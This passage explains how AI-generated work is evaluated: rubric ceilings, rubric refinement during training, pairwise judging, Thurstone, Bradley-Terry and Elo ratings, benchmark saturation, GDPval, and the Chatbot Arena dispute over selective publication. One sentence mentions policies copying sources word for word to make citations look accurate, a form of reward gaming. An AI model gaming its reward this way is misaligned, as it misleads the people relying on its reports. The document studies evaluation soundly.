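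Some agents also ranked differently on the rubric than on passes. Gemini 3.5 Flash tied for the most passes, with 8 out of 72, but averaged only 46.5% on the rubric. GPT-5.4 passed half as often in the same software and averaged about 63%. The four judges' scores agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.93, so random noise in the judging can't explain the difference. All four judges were OpenAI or Anthropic models, and those companies' agents earned the highest rubric scores, so the judges may have given higher scores to work that resembled their own. The agents may also have deserved those scores, since Diks and colleagues read a sample of attempts and found that OpenAI and Anthropic agents most often did substantial analysis and then failed at the final decision.

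They conclude that rubric scores are useful for diagnosis but can't replace the pass mark. However, the pass mark rejects valid conclusions that its authors didn't anticipate. Chen and colleagues describe work that used both kinds of signal in training, with automatic checks for closed problems and rubrics for open-ended questions. The mixture did better than either alone.

### When two reports both earn full marks

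The formula can't give more than 1. Two battery reports can meet all three items, cite everything correctly and score 14/14, even if only one examines what would happen to sales if a subsidy ended. Zhang and colleagues argue that failures at the high end of the scale do the most damage in training, because training pushes the policy toward high scores.

Their argument starts from a standard result. If training balances the reward *r* against staying close to the starting policy π₀, the best possible trained policy is

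$$\pi_r(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where a smaller β means a stronger push toward high rewards. Suppose the starting policy's answers have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. After training, 63% of the policy's answers are of the kind that scored in the top tenth before. Mistakes in ranking that top tenth therefore affect most of what the trained model writes, while mistakes among the poor answers hardly matter. Zhang and colleagues calculated what happens if a reward puts the best answers in reverse order. The policy's win rate against the starting model held up under weak training and collapsed under stronger training. A reward that ranked only the best 10% of answers correctly soon came close to the best possible result.

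Their theorem assumes that there are no ties, but the formula also shows what ties would do. If the best 20% of the starting policy's answers all receive full marks, the score gives no basis for favouring any of them over the others. The average answer then can't rise above the 90th percentile of the starting policy's answers, however hard the policy is trained.

The remedy is to look for differences between answers that already score well. The method scores a pool of answers to one request with the current rubric and picks the top two. A model then describes how they differ and turns the difference into a new or sharper rubric item, and the process repeats with the revised rubric. In one medical example, two strong answers tied until a new item required them to mention that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them did.

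To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with five versions of the rubrics. They took "good" answers from a weaker Gemini model and "great" answers from a stronger one, and for the last version they added answers from several other strong models. The table shows how often the trained model's answers beat those of a stronger related model, Qwen3-8B. The last column shows how often the better of two strong answers scored higher under the rubric, with ties counted as errors.

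| Rubric | General | Health | Finance | Accuracy on strong pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the request alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% |
| Refined with 1 good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% |
| Refined with 1 great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% |
| Refined with 4 great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Refined with 4 great and varied pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% |

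Better answers led to more useful items, as the theory predicts. The last row fits less well, because the varied pairs produced the best policies but a slightly less accurate rubric than the row above. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged the answers for the win rates. Zhang and colleagues chose this so that rubric and judge would share one standard, but it means the win rates can't show whether people would prefer the answers. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics are a more independent test, and the score on them rose from 0.300 to 0.351. Training the model only to imitate the stronger model's answers gave a win rate of 35.9% on general requests, not far behind the best rubric, though it did much worse on health and finance.

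### Vague items and systems that don't differ

Scores can bunch together at the top for two reasons. An item may be too vague. For example, a report that names one company and a report that compares ten might both pass "discusses competitors". Or the item may be precise and every system meets it, as when every report gives the correct market size. Rewriting the vague item would reveal differences between the reports, but rewriting the precise one wouldn't, because the reports don't differ on that point. The pass rates look the same in both cases. One way to tell them apart is to score work that experts consider clearly better and see whether it does better on the item.

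*DistressBench* includes a comparison of this kind. Its clinicians prepared a reference reply for every conversation, and these replies earned 0.987 of the available credit. The median of the 25 models tested earned 0.714 and the best earned 0.884, which leaves the best model 0.103 of measured headroom. *BetterBench* (2024), a guide to good benchmark practice, recommends stating a floor and a ceiling so that users can see whether progress is still possible.

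Models had much more room to improve on some criteria than on others. On avoiding moralising, they barely differed: the median model met 98.2% of the weighted items and the best model 99.2%. On calming the user, the figures were 46.0% and 74.6%. On the disclaimer items, 22 of the 25 models met only 5% to 11%, but one met 84.6%. Without that model, the items might have seemed badly worded or impossible to meet. Rein and colleagues had also thought that models no longer differed at identifying a crisis, until they expanded the test from 15 models to 25. A finding that models don't differ on an item therefore holds only for the models tested.

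The figure of 0.103 needs some caution because the clinicians could see the rubric while they prepared their replies, and the models couldn't. A model had also drafted 659 of the 718 replies before clinicians revised them. The 0.987 shows that a single reply can meet nearly all the items, but it doesn't show what a clinician would score unaided. The average also doesn't show how often a model reached the maximum score. The best model met every item in 40.4% of conversations, so better replies to those couldn't have raised its score. The median model met every item in only 2.3%.

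It's also unclear how much closing the gap would improve care. Longer replies tended to score higher, and the top-scoring model's replies had a median length of 747 words, more than twice what is typical. A simple adjustment for length moved that model from first place to seventh, though this may be too harsh, since naming a crisis line or making a safety plan takes words. Rein and colleagues found only weak evidence that the score matches clinicians' overall judgment of a reply.

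The judge can distort headroom too. *Verify with Caution* (2025) compared two automatic judges of factual accuracy that were equally accurate on the same summaries. One underestimated the headroom by 12.3% and the other overestimated it by 11.2%, because their mistakes went in opposite directions. An error of that size could hide most of the headroom in *DistressBench*. Rein and colleagues did check their panel of three model judges against clinicians, and the panel agreed with the clinicians slightly more than the clinicians agreed with one another.

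### Adding items as the work improves

If a rubric lacks headroom because it lacks items, someone can add them. Rezaei and colleagues do this automatically at every step of training. For each request, the current policy and a control each write eight answers. The control is either the model from before training or the policy from the previous step. Another model compares the answers in pairs, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns them into weighted items. After it removes duplicates, about eight new items remain. The judge then scores the policy's answers on both the original human-written items and the new ones.

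Suppose two battery reports both score 14/14, but a comparison shows that only one gives a range of outcomes for its forecast. Adding a rubric item for that range, with a weight of 4, puts that report at 18/18 and the other at 14/18, or 0.78. If these two reports are the whole group, their GRPO advantages change from 0 for both, which gives no training signal, to 1 and −1.

Rezaei and colleagues support the method with a bound on how far an incomplete rubric can mislead training. They assume that true quality is a weighted sum over all the items that matter, some of which are in the rubric and some not. If *g*_U is the direction in which true quality would push the policy and *g*_R is the direction in which the rubric pushes it, then

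$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2}\;\cdot\;\lVert w_I \rVert_1$$

The first factor measures how sensitive the policy's answers are to changes in its parameters, and the second is the total weight of the missing items. Adding an item that matters lowers the largest possible error. But the bound assumes the items already in the rubric are right, so it doesn't cover cases where the second model adds a bad one.

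The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on everyday requests. The first column is the score on fixed, human-written rubrics for new requests. The other columns are win rates on AlpacaEval, on AlpacaEval with a correction for answer length, and on Arena-Hard, a similar test with harder requests.

| Items used in training | Rubric score | AlpacaEval | Length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
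|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Human-written items | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Plus fixed general items | 59.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| Plus items from single answers | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| Plus items from pairs, control from before training | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| Plus items from pairs, control from previous step | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

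Looking at single answers worked about as well as comparing pairs on the rubric score, but comparing pairs was clearly better on the two outside tests. The AlpacaEval win rate rose from 46.4% to 55.0%, but the gain was only between 2.4 and 3.5 points after correcting for length. By that measure, the human-written items alone hadn't improved the model. Much of the gain in win rate may therefore come from longer answers.

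*DR Tulu* also removes rubric items. Each question starts with a permanent set of items that a model writes after a web search. At every training step, a model reads the policy's answers and proposes more items, which can reward a new strength or penalise a bad habit, such as copying sources word for word to make citations look accurate. After the judge scores all the answers, the method drops any added item on which they all scored the same, ranks the rest by how widely the scores spread, and keeps only a limited number from the top. This keeps the rubric short and focused on differences between answers, but a wide spread doesn't prove that a difference matters. The permanent items keep basic requirements in the rubric even when every answer meets them.

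The complete training process raised the model's average on the four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. Only a small part of this gain came from changing the items. When *DR Tulu* compared changing rubrics with the permanent items alone, the difference was at most 2 points, although it widened as training went on. The method also worked without a strong model to write and judge the items. After 1,000 steps, the average had risen by 5.7 points with GPT models in those roles and by 4.4 with the small model that *DR Tulu* started from.

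Once the items change, a score of 0.8 is no longer comparable to a 0.8 from earlier in training, so both studies measured progress on fixed tests. The methods also depend on the answers they compare. Rezaei and colleagues tell their second model to base every new item on one of the two answers, not on its own knowledge. If no battery report considers the end of a subsidy, comparing the reports will not produce an item that rewards doing so. To widen the range of possible items, Zhang and colleagues use answers from stronger models, and *DR Tulu* uses material from the web.

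## Judging two pieces of work against each other

When two battery reports both earn full marks, someone can look for a difference between them and write a new rubric item about it. A judge can also skip the new item and decide which report is better.

### Running a comparison

The judge receives the original request, any files that came with it, and two pieces of work that answer it. Nothing in the work should reveal who made it, since a judge may favour a report just because it came from a famous consultancy. The judge then picks the better piece or declares a tie.

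The judge then compares the two reports again in reverse order, because model judges especially may favour a report for its position. Under a cautious rule, a report wins only if the judge prefers it both times, and any other result is a tie. A judge that always picked the first report would then produce only ties, so neither report would gain from its position.

Authorship is hard to hide completely. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files their experts compared but did not change the files' style or content. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok. An expert who knew these habits could have guessed which model had produced a file.

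The way ties are counted also affects the result. Suppose that in 100 comparisons with a professional, a model wins 40, ties 20 and loses 40. If a tie counts as half a win, the model scores 50%. But on "wins or ties", the figure usually quoted for GDPval, the model and the professional both score 60%. A model can therefore score above 50% on that measure while losing slightly more often than it wins.

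### From Thurstone to school essays

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published his law of comparative judgment, which turns comparisons into measurements. People can often tell which of two weights feels heavier, even if they couldn't put a number on either. Thurstone assumed that an object makes a slightly different impression each time someone judges it, and that these impressions follow a normal distribution around the object's position on a scale. In the simplest version of the law, the impressions of all objects have the same standard deviation σ and vary independently. If drafts A and B have positions *q*_A and *q*_B, then

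$$\Pr(B \text{ beats } A) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{q_B - q_A}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the √2 appears because both impressions vary. If judges prefer draft B in 76% of comparisons, B is one σ above A. At 92% it is two σ above. The method needs some disagreement, because if B won every time, the result would show that the gap was large but not how large.

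Researchers later applied the idea to school essays. Instead of marking each essay, teachers choose the better of two, and software uses their choices to place all the essays on a scale. Whitehouse and Pollitt explain in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement* that this can cancel out differences in how strict teachers are. A strict marker might give two essays 12 and 14, while a lenient marker gives them 15 and 17. The pupils' marks depend partly on who read the essays, but both markers would choose the second essay in a comparison. Comparison removes only strictness that affects both essays equally, so a teacher who cares too much about spelling will still favour the better speller.

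### Is comparing more reliable than marking?

Alastair Pollitt, who helped develop an adaptive version of the method, claimed in 2012 that it was also more reliable than marking with a rubric. Later researchers found this too optimistic for the number of comparisons that studies usually collect. Much of the dispute is about scale separation reliability, the statistic behind the claim. *The reliability of adaptive comparative judgment* (Bramley, 2015) describes it as the proportion of "true" variance in the essays' estimated positions. If these positions have a variance of 4, and estimation error accounts for 1 of that, the reliability is 0.75.

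In the adaptive version, software uses the results so far to decide which essays to pair next. It tends to pair essays that seem close in quality, because the result of comparing an excellent essay with a terrible one is predictable. This reduces the number of judgments needed, but it can also make the reliability figure too high. Suppose all the essays are equally good and the judges choose at random. Some essays will win their first few comparisons by luck. The software then pairs them mostly with other lucky essays, so they are rarely compared with the unlucky ones and the early results go largely uncorrected. The estimated positions stay spread out, and the reliability calculation counts that spread as a real difference in quality.

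Bramley ran simulations and concluded that adaptive pairing had inflated the reliability figures in published studies. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* covers the resulting dispute with the software's developers, who modified their algorithm in response. Vitello and Bramley (2017) studied the problem again in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*. When researchers had exam work judged without adaptive pairing, reliability was only 0.72. The adaptive scale had higher reliability but was not more valid, since the non-adaptive scale matched outside measures slightly better.

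A more direct check is to have two separate groups of judges compare the same essays and see whether their scales agree. Kinnear, Jones and Davies note in *Comparative judgement as a research tool* that researchers widely use both scale separation and a split-halves estimate, which correlates the results of two halves of the judging. No More Marking, which runs a large comparative judgement platform, calls scale separation reliability "contentious and arguably opaque" in its guidance *Reliability* and recommends also reporting the agreement between independent groups.

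The school research gives good reason to think that comparison removes differences in strictness between markers, but it doesn't establish that comparison is more reliable than rubric marking overall. A high scale separation figure from an adaptive study can't fairly be compared with the agreement between two people who marked with a rubric. The same caution applies to rankings of AI systems in which early results determine the later pairs.

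### Comparing answers that are all correct

Newer evidence on AI systems addresses the narrower question of whether a judge can still tell models apart when all their answers are right. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), researchers from LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and other institutes tested this by simulating saturation with older results. They grouped models by the half-year of their release and used seven or eight models from the previous period as references for assessing each group. They treated benchmark questions as saturated if the three strongest reference models had all solved them, and used the remaining, harder questions to measure each model's ability.

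The judges saw up to 100 saturated questions per subject, and only transcripts that ended in a correct answer. A transcript records the model's work, including its visible reasoning and any tool use. In the pairwise method, the judge read two transcripts for the same question and decided which came from the more capable model, then repeated the comparison with the order reversed. The researchers first compared reference models of known ability with each other to measure how strongly the judge's choices tracked ability. They then placed each new model on the scale by comparing it with the reference models. In the pointwise method, the judge rated one transcript at a time from 1 to 10.

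As a baseline, the researchers predicted that every new model would have the average ability of the reference models, since a set of correct answers provides no other information when only the scores are kept. The main sample was 16 models, eight from late 2025 and eight from early 2026. The table shows the mean squared error of the predicted abilities.

| Subject | Baseline | Pointwise scoring | Pairwise judging |
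|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 1.41 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 1.48 | 0.26 |
| All four | 1.37 | 1.01 | 0.26 |

An overall error of 0.26 means predictions were typically off by about half a unit, on a scale where the late-2025 models spanned about two units in coding. Predictions from simple features of the text, such as its length and the rate of hedging words, had an error of 0.86. On the study's main statistical test, which also penalises unstable predictions, only pairwise judging clearly beat the baseline overall. By subject, its advantage was significant in coding and cybersecurity but not in science or mathematics.

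The researchers also repeated the test for science and mathematics on earlier periods, back to early 2024. Pairwise judging did not improve on the baseline in four of the ten cases: mathematics in early 2024, early 2025 and early 2026, and science in late 2024. Pointwise scoring was more accurate than pairwise judging in four of the ten cases.

The worst failure was in mathematics in early 2025, when the new models first included some that write out long reasoning before answering. The squared error was 0.24 for the three new models without such reasoning and 6.20 for the five with it. The judges were older models, and they underestimated the reasoning models by two to three units. Hiding the reasoning roughly halved the error, so the length of the text can't be the whole explanation. The references also go out of date. In science, the error for the early-2026 models was 0.25 with references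 from late 2025 and 10.39 with references from 2023.

The "saturated" questions were not all easy for every model, since a question qualified once three reference models had solved it. When the researchers kept only the questions that every model in the period had solved, the error of pairwise judging rose from 19% of the baseline's to 49%. It was still 19% in coding but 118% in science, slightly worse than with no judging. Science answers are often short, while two agents that both repair a program may do so in very different ways, which gives a judge more to compare.

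One example shows both the strength and the weakness of the method. Two models correctly answered a multiple-choice question in quantum physics. The weaker one relied on a standard result, while the stronger one derived the result and wrote three times as much. Rated separately, both transcripts got 6 out of 10. Side by side, the judge preferred the stronger model whichever transcript came first. But the judge never noticed a mistake in the derivation, which claimed that the squares of two eigenvalues add up to 1 when they add up to 2. It chose the right model because a derivation was present, regardless of whether it was sound.

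The judges were also picking the more capable model, which isn't quite the same as picking the better piece of work, since a user might well prefer the short answer. Pairwise judging also involved more judgments, because it compared each answer with those of several references, while the pointwise judge rated each answer once. That probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because pairwise judging still beat the baseline in coding and cybersecurity with only a tenth of the questions, which took about as much judging as pointwise scoring. In at least one case, mathematics in early 2026, judging more questions made the pairwise predictions worse, as one would expect if the judge kept repeating the same error.

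### The opponent decides the headroom

A win rate can rise only while the opponent still wins some comparisons. Suppose a system starts level with a fixed opponent and each new version improves by one σ. Under Thurstone's formula, its win rate goes from 50% to 76%, then 92%, 98% and 99.8%. The fourth improvement is as large as the first, but it adds less than two percentage points instead of 26. If each version were compared with the one before it, every new version would win 76% of the time.

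GDPval compares models against a fixed opponent. Patwardhan and colleagues recruited professionals with at least four years' experience, and 14 on average, to write 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task comes with a deliverable made by a professional, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal document. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared that deliverable with the models' work. Each model attempted each of these tasks three times, and three experts judged each attempt, which gave 1,980 comparisons per model.

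When GDPval launched in autumn 2025, the technology news site Futurism reported that GPT-4o, then more than a year old, had won or tied 13.7% of its comparisons. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 47.6%. By December 2025, a review of GDPval was discussing a figure of 70.9%, and a 2026 conference poster by Patwardhan and colleagues put the top model at about 74%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, published on 23 April 2026, reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These later figures can be compared with the launch results only to the extent that the judging stayed the same, and OpenAI was reporting on its own model.

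The leading models now usually match or beat the professionals' work, which no model did at first, so comparing models against that work is now a poor way to tell the best ones apart. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that the standard GPT-5.5 outscored the more expensive Pro version, which got 82.3%, but on 220 tasks a gap of 2.6 points could easily be chance.

A model may also be unable to gain the last few points of win rate, because experts disagree. Ignoring ties, the 71% agreement between GDPval's experts is what would happen if each independently picked the better piece about 82% of the time. A model whose work was always better, but only by the usual margin, would then win about 82% of its comparisons. Larger margins are easier to see, so a model could win more than that. But when Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review tasks that GPT-5 had lost, 23% of the ratings favoured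 GPT-5's work.

Once a fixed opponent nearly always loses, beating it becomes another pass mark. Evaluators can replace it with a stronger opponent, as Patwardhan and colleagues propose, but win rates against the old and new opponents aren't directly comparable.

An agent that revises its own work can keep its best battery report so far and compare each new draft with it. If the new draft wins, it becomes the report to beat. The standard rises as the reports improve, so nobody has to decide in advance how good a report can get. However, the judge may pick a new draft that is no better. If the two drafts are equally good and the judge guesses, the new one wins half the time, and the record of wins looks like steady progress. Requiring the new draft to win in both presentation orders would cut this to a quarter of the time, provided the two guesses were independent.

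In training, the opponent can also be an earlier version of the policy, like the control that Rezaei and colleagues used to find new rubric items. Updating that control at every step made little difference to their results.

The third option is to compare current rivals with each other. The *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, derives Elo ratings from blind comparisons of models' work on GDPval's 220 public tasks. These ratings can still separate the models after all of them surpass the professionals. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra was about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the second version of this test. Astra used 24 turns per task and Sol used 45, so Astra may have put less work into each deliverable. Comparing both models with a fixed professional standard might not have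 revealed the drop if both won most of the time. But when models are compared with each other, a model's rating can fall because a competitor improved, even if the model produces the same work as before.

### What a win leaves out

A comparison ranks two pieces of work without showing whether either is good enough to use. A plain win rate therefore counts a dangerous answer and a slightly thin one equally as losses. In GDPval, the second group of experts rated the work that GPT-5 had lost with, and their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Roughly 3% of all the ratings were "catastrophic", a category that covers work such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud.

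The difference matters when a firm decides whether to use the model. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the time saved if a professional tries GPT-5 once, spends 109 minutes reviewing the result, and redoes the task whenever the model's work is worse than a professional's. A task takes 404 minutes by hand on average, and GPT-5 won 39% of the time, so the professional would work only 1.12 times as fast as without the model. If the professional redid only the bad and catastrophic work, about 18% of tasks, the same arithmetic would give a speed-up of roughly 2.2 times, ignoring any catastrophic errors the review misses. The firm can't determine from the win rate alone which estimate applies.

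A verdict also doesn't show why the losing work lost. Patwardhan and colleagues had to ask their experts for written reasons and then sort them into groups. Claude, Gemini and Grok had lost mostly because they didn't follow instructions, while GPT-5 had lost mostly because of formatting errors. To address those errors, the researchers instructed GPT-5 to check its work before finishing, including by converting its files to images and inspecting them. The share of its PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

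Finally, comparing everything with everything is expensive. With *N* pieces of work, the number of pairs is

$$\frac{N(N-1)}{2}$$

Eight reports make 28 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, or 9,900 judgments if the judge sees each pair in both orders. A pointwise judge would need only a hundred. GDPval's comparisons took experts over an hour each, so comparing a hundred reports, even in one order, would take more than two years of full-time work. Model judges are far cheaper, but they need just as many judgments. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, pairwise judging cost $55 to $105 for each half-year of models, while pointwise scoring cost $2 to $7. Comparing every report with a single fixed opponent takes only one judgment per report, but it can't rank reports that all clearly beat that opponent. Another option is to judge only some of the pairs and estimate the full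 ranking from them, as Elo ratings and tournaments do.

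## From comparisons to ratings and rewards

A judge can place a hundred reports on one scale without comparing all 4,950 pairs. If report B usually beats A, and C usually beats B, then C probably beats A, so each comparison also gives some information about reports that weren't in it. Rating systems use these inferences to give each report a score. AI companies use them to rank models, and some researchers now use rankings as rewards in training.

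### The Bradley-Terry model and Elo ratings

In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model that does the same job as Thurstone's with simpler arithmetic. Each competitor has a strength *s*, a positive number, and

$$\Pr(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}$$

A competitor three times as strong as its opponent therefore wins three times out of four. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess player, designed the ratings that chess players use. In their usual modern form, they are Bradley-Terry strengths on a logarithmic scale, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A's chance of winning, also called its expected score, is

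$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where *R* is a rating. After each game, A's rating changes to

$$R_A' = R_A + K\,(S_A - E_A)$$

where *S*_A is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. The constant *K* sets how far a single result can move a rating.

For example, when a model rated 1500 is compared with one rated 1600, its expected score is 1/(1 + 10^0.25), or 0.36. If it wins and *K* is 32, it gains 32 × 0.64 = 20.5 points. It rises to about 1520, and its opponent falls to about 1580. If the favourite had won, it would have taken only 11.5 points from the weaker model. A draw would have given the weaker model 4.5 points, since a draw counts as 0.5, which is above its expected score.

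### One game at a time, or all at once

Elo's update uses each result once and then discards it, so the final ratings depend on the order of the games. Suppose two models start with equal ratings and play ten games with *K* at 32. A wins the first five and B wins the last five. The record is even, but B finishes 50 points ahead, which implies that it should win 57% of future games. If the order were reversed, A would finish 50 points ahead. Giving recent games more weight makes sense in chess, where players improve and decline, so recent games are better evidence of their current strength. But a model whose weights never change doesn't improve or decline, so the 50-point gap is an error.

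The alternative is to fit the Bradley-Terry model to all the games together. A computer looks for the ratings that make the observed results most probable, which means maximising

$$\sum_{\text{games}} \log \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_{\text{loser}} - R_{\text{winner}})/400}}$$

The best-fitting ratings predict exactly as many wins for each model as it actually won. In the ten-game example, both models get the same rating, whatever the order of the games. Only the differences between ratings affect the fit, so someone has to set the scale by choosing a rating for one model, the anchor.

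*Ranking Unraveled*, a study of rating methods for language models, lists inconsistent rankings among Elo's problems. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes Elo rankings as highly dependent on settings that users choose, such as *K*. Bradley-Terry has no such settings, and it may be the best choice for large datasets with comparisons spread evenly across models. Many leaderboards that advertise "Elo" scores fit Bradley-Terry and then convert the result to Elo's scale. Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluates models, does this and counts a tie as half a win for each side.

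Counting ties this way loses some information. Two battery reports that a judge calls equal in all 100 comparisons get the same rating as two reports that each win 50 times. The first two may be nearly interchangeable, while the second two may appeal to different readers. Some extensions of the model give ties their own probability.

A rating also needs a margin of error. When two evenly matched models play 100 games, the 95% margin on the gap between their ratings is about 68 points either way. After 1,000 games, it's still about 21 points. The margin can be somewhat smaller on a leaderboard with many models, because each model's games against the others also help determine its rating.

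Collecting more comparisons doesn't make ratings accurate if the competitors don't fit on one scale. Suppose a judge prefers battery report A to B for its sources, B to C for its forecast, and C to A because it is shorter. Each report has one win and one loss, so Bradley-Terry rates all three equally and predicts an even contest for every pair. It would do the same if the judge made each of those choices 90 times out of 100, so its predictions would be wrong for every pair, however small the ratings' margins of error.

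Predicting held-out comparisons can detect this. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether the preferences of maze-running agents fitted a single scale. On such a scale the logarithms of the odds add up, so if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C 84% of the time. They fitted ratings to three quarters of the pairs, used them to predict the favourite in each remaining pair, and were right about 90% of the time. The same check works for reports or models, and a poor result would mean that a single rating hides real disagreement about what is better.

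### A scale with no top

Rearranging the formula for the expected score gives A's lead over an opponent that it beats with probability *p*:

$$R_A - R_B = 400 \log_{10} \frac{p}{1-p}$$

As *p* approaches 1, the lead grows without limit, so a small change in a win rate near 100% produces a large change in the lead. The table shows the lead implied by different results in 100 games, and how far it would drop if one win had been a loss.

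| Wins out of 100 | Lead in points | Drop after one more loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 7 |
| 76 | 200 | 9 |
| 90 | 382 | 18 |
| 99 | 798 | 122 |

If each new model beats the previous leader 90% of the time, every release adds another 382 points, and the formula has no upper limit. A rating therefore has headroom that a rubric score lacks. But this headroom is useful only while some opponents are close enough in strength for the results to be informative. In the last row, a single lucky or mistaken verdict moves the lead by 122 points. A model that wins all 100 games has no finite rating, because a larger lead always fits the results better.

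Comparing models with closer opponents reduces the problem. Suppose two models' true ratings are 800 points apart. If they play 100 games against each other, the standard error of the measured gap is roughly 175 points. If each instead plays 50 games against a model halfway between them, the standard error falls to about 120. But the two models never play each other, so this estimate relies on the odds combining as the rating model assumes. If judges value different things at the bottom and the top of the scale, the calculated gap may not match the result of a direct comparison.

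### Inside a current leaderboard

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses such a scale for open-ended professional work. Each model gets a command line and a web browser, and produces files such as a stage plan for a touring band. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model attempts the 220 tasks once, a panel of judges compares the results in pairs, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has a rating of 1600 on the scale.

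In November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Its lead of 266 points over the anchor implies a win rate of about 82%, and its lead of 9 points over second place implies a win rate of 51%. Its rating has a margin of error of 26 points either way, which overlaps with the margins of the next five entries, so the order at the top is largely undecided. On an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra trailed GPT-5.6 Sol by 45 points, which implies a win rate of 44% for GPT-6 Astra.

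The ratings also depend on the anchor and the judge. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes a version of GDPval-AA in which Gemini 3 Pro was the only judge and GPT-5.2 led with 1428. The top rating is now 438 points higher, but that difference doesn't measure how much the best model has improved.

The methodology page explains its statistics more fully for a related test, AA-Briefcase, in which models work on tasks from multi-week business projects. One of three judge models makes each pairwise choice. The ratings come from a variant of Bradley-Terry called Crowd-BT, which allows for judges who sometimes pick the wrong side. If a judge reports the better piece correctly with probability η, and A would beat B with probability *p* before an error-free judge, the judge picks A with probability

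$$\eta\,p + (1-\eta)(1-p)$$

With η at 0.9, a model that should win 99% of its comparisons wins only 89%. Plain Bradley-Terry would convert that 89% into a lead of 367 points, while Crowd-BT recovers the full 798. When Artificial Analysis switched AA-Briefcase to this method, the scores shifted but the order stayed largely the same. The order is therefore more trustworthy than the exact point gap between two models.

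AA-Briefcase also counts towards Artificial Analysis's overall index of model intelligence, which requires scores between 0 and 1. The company subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, then sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. The rating has no upper limit, but any rating above 2,500 counts as 2,500 in the index. The company may change these limits as models improve.

### Choosing which result to publish

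Ratings also rely on the published results being a fair sample, which was the central issue in a dispute over Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, explains that visitors to the site type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models chosen at random, and pick the one they prefer. The resulting leaderboard became one of the most influential in the field.

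*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that some companies could distort the Chatbot Arena leaderboard by privately testing several variants of a model and publishing only the one that scored best. In the most extreme case the paper found, one provider tested 27 private variants.

Publishing only the highest-rated variant can raise a score even if the variants are equally good. Suppose a company submits ten identical copies of a model, and chance shifts each rating by a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest of the ten ratings will be 15 points too high, and the highest of 27 about 20 points too high. Bradley-Terry's margin of error doesn't cover this, because it is calculated as if the published rating were the only one.

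Arena's *Our response* disputed the size of the effect and the charge of favouritism. It said the study's plot suggesting gains of more than 100 points was a simulation with an arbitrary spread, unrelated to real Arena scores. Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. It also pointed out that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as it had capacity for. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since Arena was defending its product and some of the critics worked at Cohere Labs, whose parent company had models on the leaderboard.

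A rough calculation supports Arena on the size of the effect. If every variant gets 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, its score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high. With only 300 votes each, it would score about 45 points too high. The number of votes therefore matters as much as the number of variants. The reply also mentions a model that was submitted twice and scored 1069 and 1054. Arena rightly says that the margins of error overlap, but a company that could choose between the two scores would still publish the higher one.

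If a provider had tested more than ten models in parallel, Arena promised to label the released model's score "provisional" until it had collected 2,000 new votes after release. New votes are a good way to correct a score that was high by luck, but if the earlier votes stay in the calculation, an equal number of new ones only halves the error.

They can't remove an advantage that comes from real differences in style. A company that tests 27 variants may find one that appeals to Arena's visitors because it is more cheerful or writes longer answers, and new visitors will like it for the same reason. Arena argues that any sizeable gain must come from a substantially better model, and that helping companies find their best model is good. This argument holds only to the extent that visitors' votes measure the quality people need elsewhere.

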